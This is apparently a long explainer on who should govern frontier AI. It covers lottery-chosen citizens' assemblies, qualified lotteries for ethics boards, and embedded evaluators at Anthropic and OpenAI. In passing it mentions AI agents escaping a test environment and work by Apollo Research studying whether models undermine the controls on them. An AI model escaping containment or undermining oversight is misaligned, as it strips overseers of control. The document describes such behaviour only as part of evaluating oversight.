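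Other campaigners want assemblies to inform negotiations between governments. A 2024 report from Connected by Data, summarised by Longterm Wiki, set out five possible models, including an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of AI summits. Connected by Data now provides the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect local assemblies to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Assemblies of this kind would be easier to arrange than one that sets the pace of AI development, since governments would only have to listen to them.

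Tang's confidence comes largely from Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements. In Tang's account, 85% of its members supported the resulting measures, which included slowing access to services that refused to comply. Tang reports that impersonation advertisements on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94% by 2025. The law that followed the assembly probably caused much of the drop, though a before-and-after figure can't separate its effect from that of other action by the platforms and police. A global assembly on the pace of AI would also lack two advantages that Taiwan had, a parliament that could bind the platforms and a public that almost entirely opposed the scams.

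### The case for choosing rulers by lot

Philosophers defended lottery-chosen bodies long before anyone proposed one for AI. Alexander Guerrero has given the fullest defence of lottocracy, a system of government in which such bodies hold binding power in place of elected ones. In *Against Elections* (2014) he proposed replacing a national legislature with many smaller ones, each responsible for a single subject such as farming or health. Each would have 300 members chosen by lot for three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. They would hear from experts, consult the public and then make law.

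Guerrero argues that elections make politicians answer to the public only if voters can tell what the politicians have done and whether it was good for them. On most subjects, he says, voters can't tell but the affected industries can, and those industries also pay for campaigns, so politicians have more reason to please them than to please voters. People chosen by lot don't need campaign money, and a company can't spend years cultivating them because it doesn't know who they will be.

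A lottery also gives everybody the same chance of office, which avoids the advantage that Manin thought elections give to distinguished people. The value of this equality depends on the size of the chance. With 100 new members a year, a British adult would have about a one in 9,000 chance of serving at some point in 60 years. In a global assembly with the same intake, the chance would be about one in a million. Even so, a fair draw from the whole world would not exclude any class of people.

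Landemore puts more weight on the quality of the decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) and *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that a group's intelligence depends partly on how differently its members think. Elections tend to fill a legislature with people of similar education and temperament. A lottery also brings in nurses and lorry drivers, who may notice problems that lawyers miss.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

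Part of Landemore's argument rests on a mathematical result that a group of weaker problem solvers can outperform a group of stronger ones if their methods differ. Suppose a model has ten dangerous flaws. Three excellent testers who trained together might all find the same six, while three weaker testers with different methods might find only four each but could find nine between them.

Lu Hong and Scott Page tested this idea in a simulation in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They placed 2,000 random values in a circle. Each simulated solver had three step lengths, checked the values that many places ahead, and moved whenever it found a higher one. In a team, when one solver got stuck, the next continued from there. Teams of ten solvers picked at random averaged about 94.5 out of 100, while teams of the ten best individual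 solvers averaged about 92.6. The best solvers used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that a sufficiently large team picked at random from a big enough pool of solvers will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individual solvers. The theorem assumes that all the solvers agree on which answers are better and are competent enough to reach a fairly good one. It also assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that for every answer short of the best, some solver can improve on it.

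The proof works because, in a huge pool, the top scorers are all copies of the single best solver, so a team of them does no better than one. A large random team will include, for each obstacle, someone who can get past it. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that this makes the theorem almost trivial, because it compares one solver who sometimes fails with a team that, by assumption, never does. She also found that the theorem was false as originally stated and needed a further assumption, and she attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity.

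In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer answered the last point by showing that teams selected for diversity could do better than random ones. But in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the original result depended on the type of problem. When values changed more smoothly, so a method that worked in one place tended to work in others, the best individuals often made the better team. Most real expertise is useful because it carries over in this way.

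The theorem gives little support to a lay assembly on AI. Most people can't reach even a fairly good answer alone about why a model escaped from a test, and people don't agree on which answers are better when the question is how much risk to accept. The theorem fits a team of safety researchers with different training much more closely. Landemore's simpler point still holds, since people with varied lives will think of harms that a uniform group would overlook.

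### Members whom voters cannot remove

The most obvious objection to a lottery-chosen legislature is that voters can't dismiss its members. A politician may lose her seat for a reckless decision, but an assembly member leaves at the end of her term whatever she decides, so the prospect of leaving gives her no reason to be careful.

Guerrero replies that elections provide little accountability, because voters know so little about what politicians do. This argument is persuasive for obscure subjects, and it matches the evidence that elected officials do worse where quality is hard to see. It is less persuasive for a decision that would dominate the news, such as stopping all frontier development for two years. Most people would know if an assembly did that, and many would want a way to reverse it.

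Landemore would let citizens demand a referendum on an assembly's decision. A country could do this and also audit members for corruption, as Athens did. There is no global electoral roll and no authority that could hold a worldwide vote, so a global assembly would lack the main remedy she offers.

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that the public needs ways to challenge decisions even after good deliberation. An assembly's members may not know how a decision affects people outside the assembly, and whoever sets the agenda can leave out awkward subjects. They therefore want outsiders to be able to organise, get independent information and bring their objections to a separate body. An assembly that sets the pace of AI would need something similar, such as a court or council that could order it to reconsider.

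### Why people who were not drawn should obey

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that binding assemblies require everyone else to defer blindly. Suppose 70% of the public opposes a new kind of model, but after three weekends of briefings an assembly approves it by 60 votes to 40. The assembly's members were like the public when they arrived, but the briefings changed their views, so their approval doesn't show that the public approves. A citizen who heard none of the briefings has to obey the decision without knowing whether she would have voted with the 60 or the 40.

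Lafont and Nadia Urbinati develop the criticism in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). They argue that an equal chance of power is very different from equal power. Everyone has a vote in every election, and between elections people can join parties, campaign and persuade one another. Under a lottery, almost no one has formal power in any given year, and people have little reason to persuade fellow citizens who won't be making the decision.

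Defenders of lottery can point out that it doesn't rank citizens by wisdom, so it avoids the comparisons that Estlund thought some qualified people would reject. They can also fairly say that some deference is unavoidable, since people already obey courts and regulators whose reasoning they haven't followed, and few have read the laws their legislators passed. But people who dislike a court's ruling can usually elect legislators to change the law. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest against assemblies that nobody can overrule, and weak against those that advise an elected government or send a proposal to a referendum.

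Tang seems to recognise part of the problem. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang wanted a global process on AI to include local meetings and online discussion, so that people who weren't drawn could take part. The meetings and discussion would inform the assembly and make its conclusions less surprising, though those people still wouldn't have a vote.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects instead that supporters of deliberation idealise citizens as calm reasoners who can set aside their interests. In real politics, groups organise and bargain for what they want. Illustrators who fear losing their work to AI need allies and bargaining power, and a few assembly seats, which they would get only by chance, would be a poor substitute.

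### Briefings and bribes

Most members would know little about frontier AI at first, so they would rely on the people who briefed them. Guerrero treats this reliance as a serious danger, since an industry that can't choose the members may try to choose the experts. In health or farming, an organiser can find many specialists with no ties to the industry, but much of the knowledge about unreleased AI models belongs to the companies that build them. The organisers could invite experts who disagree and let members call their own witnesses, but all of them might rely on the same company data.

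Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick (2021), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, doubt that a lottery prevents capture. An ordinary person who suddenly holds power has no party watching over her and no political career to protect, so an interest group may find her easier to win over than a politician. Instead of a cash bribe, the group could offer her a well-paid job after her term, which would be hard to tell from an honest job offer.

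Suppose a six-month delay would cost a company $2 billion, and an assembly of 100 is almost evenly divided. The company could offer five members $10 million each and spend only 2.5% of what it stood to lose. Guerrero's supporters can reply that bribery is a crime, that one honest member could expose the scheme, and that a large assembly makes secrecy harder. A secret ballot would also help, because the company couldn't check whether the members had voted as promised, though the public couldn't check how they had voted either.

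The voting rule matters as much as the size of the assembly. Snohomish County's assembly required 80% support for a proposal. If a global assembly of 100 needed that much support to stop a model, a company could protect its release by winning over 21 members. If companies instead needed 80% support to release a model, they would have to win over 80 members. This second rule would protect better against corruption, but it would also let 21 members block a model that the other 79 wanted.

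### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich gives five reasons to oppose the wider demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. The demand doesn't meet a real need for legitimacy, and it duplicates institutions that democracies already have. Participation takes time and money, which leads to injustices of its own. People who take part will overlook some moral problems. Finally, participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it, such as biased algorithms.

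The first reason is convincing for many ordinary products, since a company doesn't need the public's permission to sell a tool that sorts photographs. It is weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the company would be exposing people to a danger they never accepted. The complaint about time also applies less to an assembly than to mass participation, because a hundred paid members take far less of the public's time than a consultation that expects everyone to respond.

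Duplication is a problem for the Edinburgh proposal because Britain already has a parliament, courts and regulators. A new assembly could give ministers an excuse to postpone decisions that those bodies could make now. Nothing similar exists for the whole world, so a global assembly would duplicate much less. Himmelreich instead proposes making administrative and executive bodies more democratic. For AI, this might mean a regulator that publishes its reasons and answers to an elected legislature. Such a regulator could start work sooner than a global assembly, and voters could hold someone responsible for what it did.

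### How much catastrophic risk to accept

Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Whether to accept this trade-off is largely a question of values, so it is a good test of what an assembly could do.

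Suppose that releasing a model now instead of next year would save 5,000 lives through faster medical research, but add a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so a simple count favours release. An assembly member could still oppose release because a disaster on that scale might be impossible to recover from, or because everyone would bear the risk while patients in rich countries got most of the benefit.

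Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to this kind of judgement. Members would decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it. They could take their time because they wouldn't have to diagnose an incident.

However, experts disagree about the probability of disaster. In this example, release saves more lives on average only if that probability is below one in 2,000. If half the experts put it at one in 10,000 and the others at one in 100, the members can't settle whether to release by deciding how much they value a life. They could decide who should carry the burden of proof, for instance by requiring a company to show before release that the risk is below a limit. That is also a judgement about values, and it may be the most useful one an assembly could make. Experts would then have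 to decide whether the company had met the requirement.

### Whether to halt a model tonight

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes parallel citizens' juries to oversee advanced AI, argues that panels could reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. That might be true for a new regulation, but they would be too slow for an emergency that lasts a weekend, such as a group of AI agents leaving its test environment. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, less time than the Swiss assembly spent in session, and a global assembly would also need interpreters for dozens of languages.

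Besides the obstacle of speed, Xiyue says that the diagnosis needs specialised knowledge and that showing the evidence to a large group might spread dangerous information. For example, a description of how the agents escaped could help someone else's agents escape.

An assembly could still decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. Its members might conclude, for example, that a missed catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. The official on duty should then estimate the chance of catastrophe and stop the model if it is above about one in 1,000. Before voting, the members would need to understand that most shutdowns near this threshold would turn out to have been unnecessary.

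Xiyue would also have an assembly judge afterwards whether officials had acted legitimately. Members could take several weeks over this and hear from the company, the official and the people affected. The review would give officials a reason to respect the limits, provided someone had the power to discipline them.

Setting the pace of AI falls between these two tests. Whether to slow development until safety research catches up is mostly a judgement about risk, but whether the research has caught up is mostly a technical question, which someone would have to answer again for each new generation of models. Landemore and Tang's assembly could make the first decision with good advice. It would need a permanent technical staff to make the second, and that staff could end up setting the pace themselves.

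### Whether the public would accept the rulings

Many people would like AI development to slow down. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In a poll that Austin cites, 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. In Britain, according to the University of Edinburgh, 60% of adults in a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. These answers suggest that an assembly that ordered a slowdown would start with some goodwill, but they don't show that people would go along with an assembly that told them to accept a model they feared.

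Research on other subjects suggests that acceptance depends a good deal on the result. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries for *Public Support for Deliberative Citizens' Assemblies Selected through Sortition* (2023). Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a dislike of elites. But people were also more supportive when they expected an assembly to reach the conclusion they wanted. Some of this support may therefore disappear when an assembly rejects the policy its supporters wanted.

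An advisory assembly has a different problem, which is that the government can reject its recommendations. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) report an experiment with 3,102 Belgians. Compared with participants who read about an ordinary decision by politicians, those who read that a government had adopted all of an assembly's recommendations thought better of the political system, and those who read that it had not adopted them thought worse of it. A government that convenes an assembly on AI and then sides with the companies could therefore lose more trust than one that never convenes an assembly.

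Referendums are a harder test than surveys, because voters decide whether to put an assembly's proposal into effect. In 2004 an assembly of 160 people in British Columbia voted almost unanimously to recommend a new voting system. About 58% of voters supported it in 2005, just short of the 60% required, but only 39% did in a second referendum in 2009. Ontario's voters rejected a similar proposal from their own assembly in 2007 by 63% to 37%. In Ireland, an assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018.

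Voters don't always approve what an assembly recommends. The Irish referendum gave a divisive change more authority than the assembly's 99 citizens could have given it alone, and the Canadian referendums let the public reject the assemblies' proposals. A British assembly on AI could also send its most important proposals to a referendum, but a global assembly could not. It would depend on governments and companies to carry out its rulings, and they would have their own reasons to ignore them.

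## Drawing lots among qualified candidates for AI ethics boards

The assemblies proposed for frontier AI would draw their members from the whole public, so most members would have to learn the subject from scratch. A company or regulator could instead draw lots among people who have already shown they understand it. *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (2023) proposes this method, under the name "qualified informed lotteries", for AI ethics boards. These boards advise a company or public body on the ethical problems its AI raises, and a few can make binding decisions.

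The proposal targets ethicswashing, setting up a board or publishing principles to look responsible without changing anything substantial. A company that chooses its own board can do this easily by picking people who are unlikely to object to its plans. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a company's directors may appoint the first members, as they did at Axon, which makes tasers. Boards then usually choose later members themselves. This makes them more independent, although the company's first choices still shape the later ones, as at Anthropic's trust.

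### Google's nine-day council

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced an outside council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. *Time* reported that Google had asked eight people to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that they were supposed to meet four times that year and discuss whether Google should work on military uses of AI.

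One of the eight, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not the right place for him to do this work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that two days later thousands of Google employees circulated a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, because of her comments on transgender people and immigration. James ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. On 4 April Google closed the council and said it was "going back to the drawing board".

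Google had picked every member, so each choice looked like an endorsement, and the company could defend James only by defending its own judgement. If it had published a standard and then drawn lots among people who met it, critics could have attacked the standard or denied that she met it, but they couldn't have accused Google of favouring her. Employees who thought her views should disqualify her would probably still have protested, but they would have had to argue for a general rule, which they could have done before anyone knew whom it would exclude.

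A lottery would not have kept the council alive, since Google could still have closed it whenever it liked.

### Setting the bar and holding the draw

In *Die Rationalität des qualifizierten Losverfahrens*, Frey, Osterloh and Rost (2021) call a lottery "qualified" if the winner is drawn from a carefully selected shortlist of suitable people. The proposal for AI ethics boards is meant as an alternative to top-down governance by experts. It combines a draw with open deliberation like that of citizens' assemblies, and gives stakeholders (the people and groups affected) a leading part. If the company or a few experts it had hired decided who was qualified, they would restore the control that the lottery is supposed to remove.

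Suppose a developer needs nine board members. Researchers, users, employees and campaigners could agree on criteria for the job, such as being able to interpret a safety test and having no recent income from the company. Everyone who met the published criteria would enter the draw, which an outside official would hold in public. The company could comment on the criteria but couldn't remove candidates.

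In Switzerland, campaigners proposed a qualified lottery for judges of the country's highest court. An expert committee would have decided which candidates could enter the draw, and the government would have appointed the committee's members for single twelve-year terms. Even with single terms, the government could have influenced the shortlist by choosing the committee's members.

A lottery limits the harm if a company gets some of its friends onto the shortlist. If nine of the 30 people on the list were friendly to the company, a draw for nine seats would give them a majority only about 6% of the time. If 18 were friendly, they would get a majority about 77% of the time. The draw would then make a captured board look impartial, which may be worse than an open appointment because the public would be less suspicious.

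### Lotteries in Basel and Venice

The University of Basel faced a similar problem when appointing professors. Powerful families had interfered, some through corruption, according to *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020). A 1718 law required candidates to prove their qualifications to the university's governing body, which decided who was eligible. If two or three candidates were eligible, a lottery decided between them. If there were more, the professors divided by lot into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a lottery picked one of the three nominees.

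At Basel, a family that wanted a professorship for a relative could not know in advance which professors would be grouped together. Even if it won over one group, its candidate had only a one in three chance of getting the post. The professors still judged candidates' scholarship, but no faction could be sure of getting its way.

Venice used lotteries mainly to choose the people who voted. To elect the Doge, the head of the republic, the Great Council drew 30 of its members by lot, and a second draw cut them to nine. The nine elected 40 people, another draw reduced these to 12, and elections and draws kept alternating until a final group of 41 elected the Doge. Anyone hoping to buy the office would not have known whom to bribe until very late.

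Frey and colleagues credit this system with more than 500 years of prosperity and stability. Berger and colleagues cite a comparison with Genoa, which adopted such methods much later and suffered repeated civil wars between its leading families. The two cities differed in other ways too, so it's hard to say how much the lotteries contributed.

The organisers of an AI ethics board could borrow from both cities. They could draw a selection committee by lot from several hundred independent researchers, lawyers and engineers, and let it choose the board by vote. This would make the selection hard to rig while still letting the committee appoint the strongest candidate. If the organisers worried that committee members would favour their own colleagues, they could ask the committee to nominate three people for each seat, then draw one of the three by lot.

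### What a lottery costs in competence

Suppose 100 people apply for a seat and reviewers score each of them. The expected loss in ability from drawing lots instead of choosing the top scorer depends on the correlation between scores and true ability, which is 1 if the scores rank everyone perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to ability. If scores and ability both follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. (Only about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean.) At a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer's expected ability is half as far above the mean, about 1.25 standard deviations, because luck and irrelevant qualities also raised the score.

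The ten highest scorers average about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so a random pick from them has an expected ability of about 0.87.

| How the seat is filled | Expected ability, correlation 0.5 | Expected ability, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Lottery among the top three | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| Lottery among the top ten | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Lottery among all 100 | 0 | 0 |

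Compared with choosing the top scorer, a lottery among the top ten loses 0.38 standard deviations at the higher correlation and 0.15 at the lower one. Both losses are about 30% of the gain from choosing the top scorer, and that gain shrinks as the score becomes less informative. The loss also grows with the size of the shortlist. A lottery among the top three loses little at either correlation, while a lottery among all 100 loses all of that gain.

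One objection to a lottery is that the best candidate will usually lose the draw. Frey and colleagues reply that nobody can identify the best candidate, because clever people reach very different judgements from the same facts and disagree about how to weigh, say, expertise against behaviour towards others. This reply is only partly convincing. If scores and ability had a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer would be more able than any given rival on the ten-person shortlist about 64% of the time. Reviewers who appointed her would often be wrong, but less often than a lottery. At a correlation of 0.2, the figure falls to about 55%, which makes the reply much stronger.

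Research on hiring gives some idea of how strongly assessments of candidates can realistically correlate with later performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2022) estimated a correlation with job performance of about 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, and about 0.19 for unstructured interviews. These figures come from ordinary jobs, in which a supervisor can watch people work and rate them.

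No comparable figure exists for AI overseers, and producing one would be hard. Reviewers can test some of the relevant skills, for example by asking candidates to find the flaws in a safety evaluation or to predict how a model will behave. It is much harder to test whether someone will stand up to a chief executive who wants to release a model, or will notice a danger nobody has seen before. If disasters are rare, even a member's record on the board may reveal little about her judgement.

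For a seat that requires a particular technical skill, it therefore makes sense to appoint the best performer on a good test, or to draw from a very short list. For the other seats, the reviewers' scores are probably closer to the unstructured interviews in predictive power, so a lottery among ten or more qualified people would only slightly reduce the quality of the people chosen. Organisers could also hold separate draws for engineers, lawyers and other specialists to ensure that someone on the board understood the tests.

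### Who applies when luck decides

A lottery could offset some of this disadvantage if it attracted better applicants. In many experiments, women avoid competition more than equally able men. Berger, Osterloh and Rost (2020), in *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness*, tested whether women would compete more readily if luck played a part. They put 420 students in Zurich into groups of three men and three women and had them add up two-digit numbers for three minutes at a time. In the last round, students could choose a fixed payment for each correct answer or enter a contest that paid the winner six times as much per answer and the losers nothing.

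When the best performer won the contest, 49% of the men entered but only 14% of the women. When a lottery among the top three decided the winner, 48% of the men and 41% of the women entered. With a lottery open to everyone, 32% of the men and 44% of the women entered. The shortlist lottery therefore removed most of the gender gap in entry while barely changing the share of men who entered. The ordinary contest produced one woman among 19 winners, compared with five among 18 in the shortlist lottery.

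Above-average performers made up a smaller share of entrants in the shortlist lottery than in the ordinary contest, although the paper says the lottery did not dilute the entrants' qualifications. Based on second-round results, they were 28 of the 61 entrants in the lottery and 29 of the 44 in the ordinary contest. The lottery drew four more above-average women but five fewer above-average men, and the number of weaker entrants rose from 15 to 33. The total number of women entering nearly tripled, but Frey and colleagues later wrote that the number of high-performing women had tripled.

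Additional weak applicants don't improve a board, though they need not weaken it if reviewers can screen them out. Even a much larger pool of equally able people would only partly make up for the ability lost by drawing lots. If 200 people applied instead of 100, and the correlation between reviewers' scores and ability was 0.5, a random pick from the top ten would have an expected ability about 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.25 for the top scorer among 100.

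The result for women is more relevant to open access. A capable engineer with no contacts in AI may see little point in competing with famous professors for a board seat, but she might apply if she knew that everyone who met the standard had the same chance. The experiment makes this plausible, though adding numbers for a few francs is very different from applying for a public role that could damage a career.

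### How winners by lot behave in office

The other study by Berger and colleagues examined whether winning a competition makes overconfident people abuse power. They divided 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a 30-question general knowledge test. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third a lottery chose the leader from the top three scorers, and in the rest a lottery chose from all six members.

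The leader then picked one of four ways to divide some money. The fairest gave each of the six people 210 points. The greediest gave the leader 370 and the others ten each, which reduced the group's total from 1,260 points to 420. The table counts leaders who chose either of the two greediest options. The figures for overconfident leaders, meaning those who thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had, come directly from the paper, and the other figures are derived from its regression results.

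| How the leader was chosen | Overconfident leaders who were greedy | Other leaders who were greedy | All leaders who were greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Overconfident leaders behaved far better after the shortlist lottery than after the competition. Berger and colleagues think this is because a lottery reminds such leaders that they owe their position partly to luck. To check whether the competition's winners had simply taken what others thought they deserved, they described the contest and its results to other students, and only 7% considered either of the greedy options appropriate.

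But leaders who were not overconfident behaved worse after the shortlist lottery, and the overall rate of greed hardly changed. Berger and colleagues call their results for underconfident leaders inconclusive and leave them to later research. The improvement among overconfident leaders would matter more for an ethics board if most of its candidates were overconfident. Most people who seek prominent posts may be, and the paper cites evidence that chief executives are more narcissistic than students. But nobody has measured overconfidence among would-be AI overseers.

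The shortlist lottery had a drawback here too, because it selected less able leaders. Leaders chosen by top score had answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while those drawn from the top three had answered about three and a half more. The experiment didn't test whether having a less able leader affected the group's performance, since the leader's only task was to divide the money.

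### Whether winners by luck have authority

S. Alexander Haslam and colleagues (1998) measured group performance in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*. In their first experiment, 188 Australian students worked in small groups on a survival exercise, which typically means ranking objects by how useful they would be after an accident in the wilderness. Groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups that picked their own leader or got one through a formal procedure. In a second experiment, groups with a randomly chosen leader also did better than groups with no leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision.

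Haslam and colleagues suggest that specially selected leaders may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of shared purpose. In-Mind's *The Vision Thing* reports that followers in such studies were more reluctant to support a leader whom the selection process had marked as fundamentally different from them. If this is right, a chair chosen by lot might get more cooperation from an ethics board's other members than one the company had presented as exceptional.

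This doesn't show that lotteries beat selection by merit. *How You Select the Leader Matters* (Roberto, 2011) reports that the formal procedure relied on students' ratings of their own leadership ability, so it may have picked people with a high opinion of themselves. *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance* explains that the experimenters chose the random leaders by alphabetical order of surname, which is close enough to chance for this purpose. In an earlier experiment by Morton Goldman and Louis Fraas (1965), groups did best when their leaders were selected for ability at the group's task, followed by groups that had elected a leader.

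Members of the groups with random leaders also thought their groups were less effective, although these groups performed better. People who had not taken part didn't foresee this result either when Haslam and colleagues asked what they expected. A board chosen by lot could therefore work well and still have a poor reputation. Swiss voters showed this kind of distrust in November 2021, when about 68% rejected the proposal to draw judges by lot, even though only qualified candidates could have entered the draw.

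An ethics board needs authority over executives, who may find it convenient to dismiss members chosen by lot as merely lucky. The members could answer that they all met a public standard and that their authority comes from the rules that set up the board. Those rules might, for example, bar the company from releasing a model until the board has reviewed it.

Without such rules, even distinguished members have little authority. Axon did not consult its ethics board before announcing plans in 2022 for taser-armed drones in schools, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Choosing those members by lot would not have given them the power to stop the announcement.

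## Embedded evaluators and the case for rotation

Axon could bypass its ethics board partly because the members worked elsewhere and knew only what the company told them. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, so they can see much more of how it trains and tests its models. They also share offices with the people they assess, perhaps for years. A rotation rule would replace them before they grew too close to the company, but the developer would then lose the outside evaluators who understood it best.

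### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

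Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts on frontier models and to hold no shares in the company. It chose its own assessor, METR, which employs the six evaluators and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

A bank can't send its government examiners home, because the law gives them the right to be there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic announced the October arrangement, but the objection still applies. No law seems to require Anthropic to keep the evaluators, so they are protected mainly by the embarrassment that expelling them would cause. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have limited how long one person may stay, or to have set a waiting period before one of the six evaluators could take a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar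 has already made a similar move, from Anthropic's trust to its management.

Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions. Redactions matter more as evaluators get deeper access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions affected them.

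A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not hand over the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so it is important that METR's evaluators have not become too friendly with the company.

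Anthropic pays its second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet. Replacing Accenture's individual evaluators every few years would not make the firm less dependent on its client.

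### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman had promised evaluators the same kind of access as Amodei, but the programme OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether it got it. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the workspace. It can't publish results about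 models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since evaluators will see information that would be valuable to a rival or a spy. But a company could also use screening to keep out an evaluator who had criticised it. Transluce could guard against this by publishing the number of people OpenAI rejected and the general reason for each rejection.

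Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay: six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

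METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between an overseer and the company it oversees. The rule is useful for individuals, but the reported interest in Goodfire suggests that a developer that can't hire an evaluator's staff might get around it by buying the evaluator.

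The pilots end after weeks or months, but this is not rotation, because nobody has to take over when an assessor leaves. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. Until then, OpenAI can consider an assessor's first report when deciding what to offer next, much as the European Commission can when it renews an expert's term.

### What the White House commitments add

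Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

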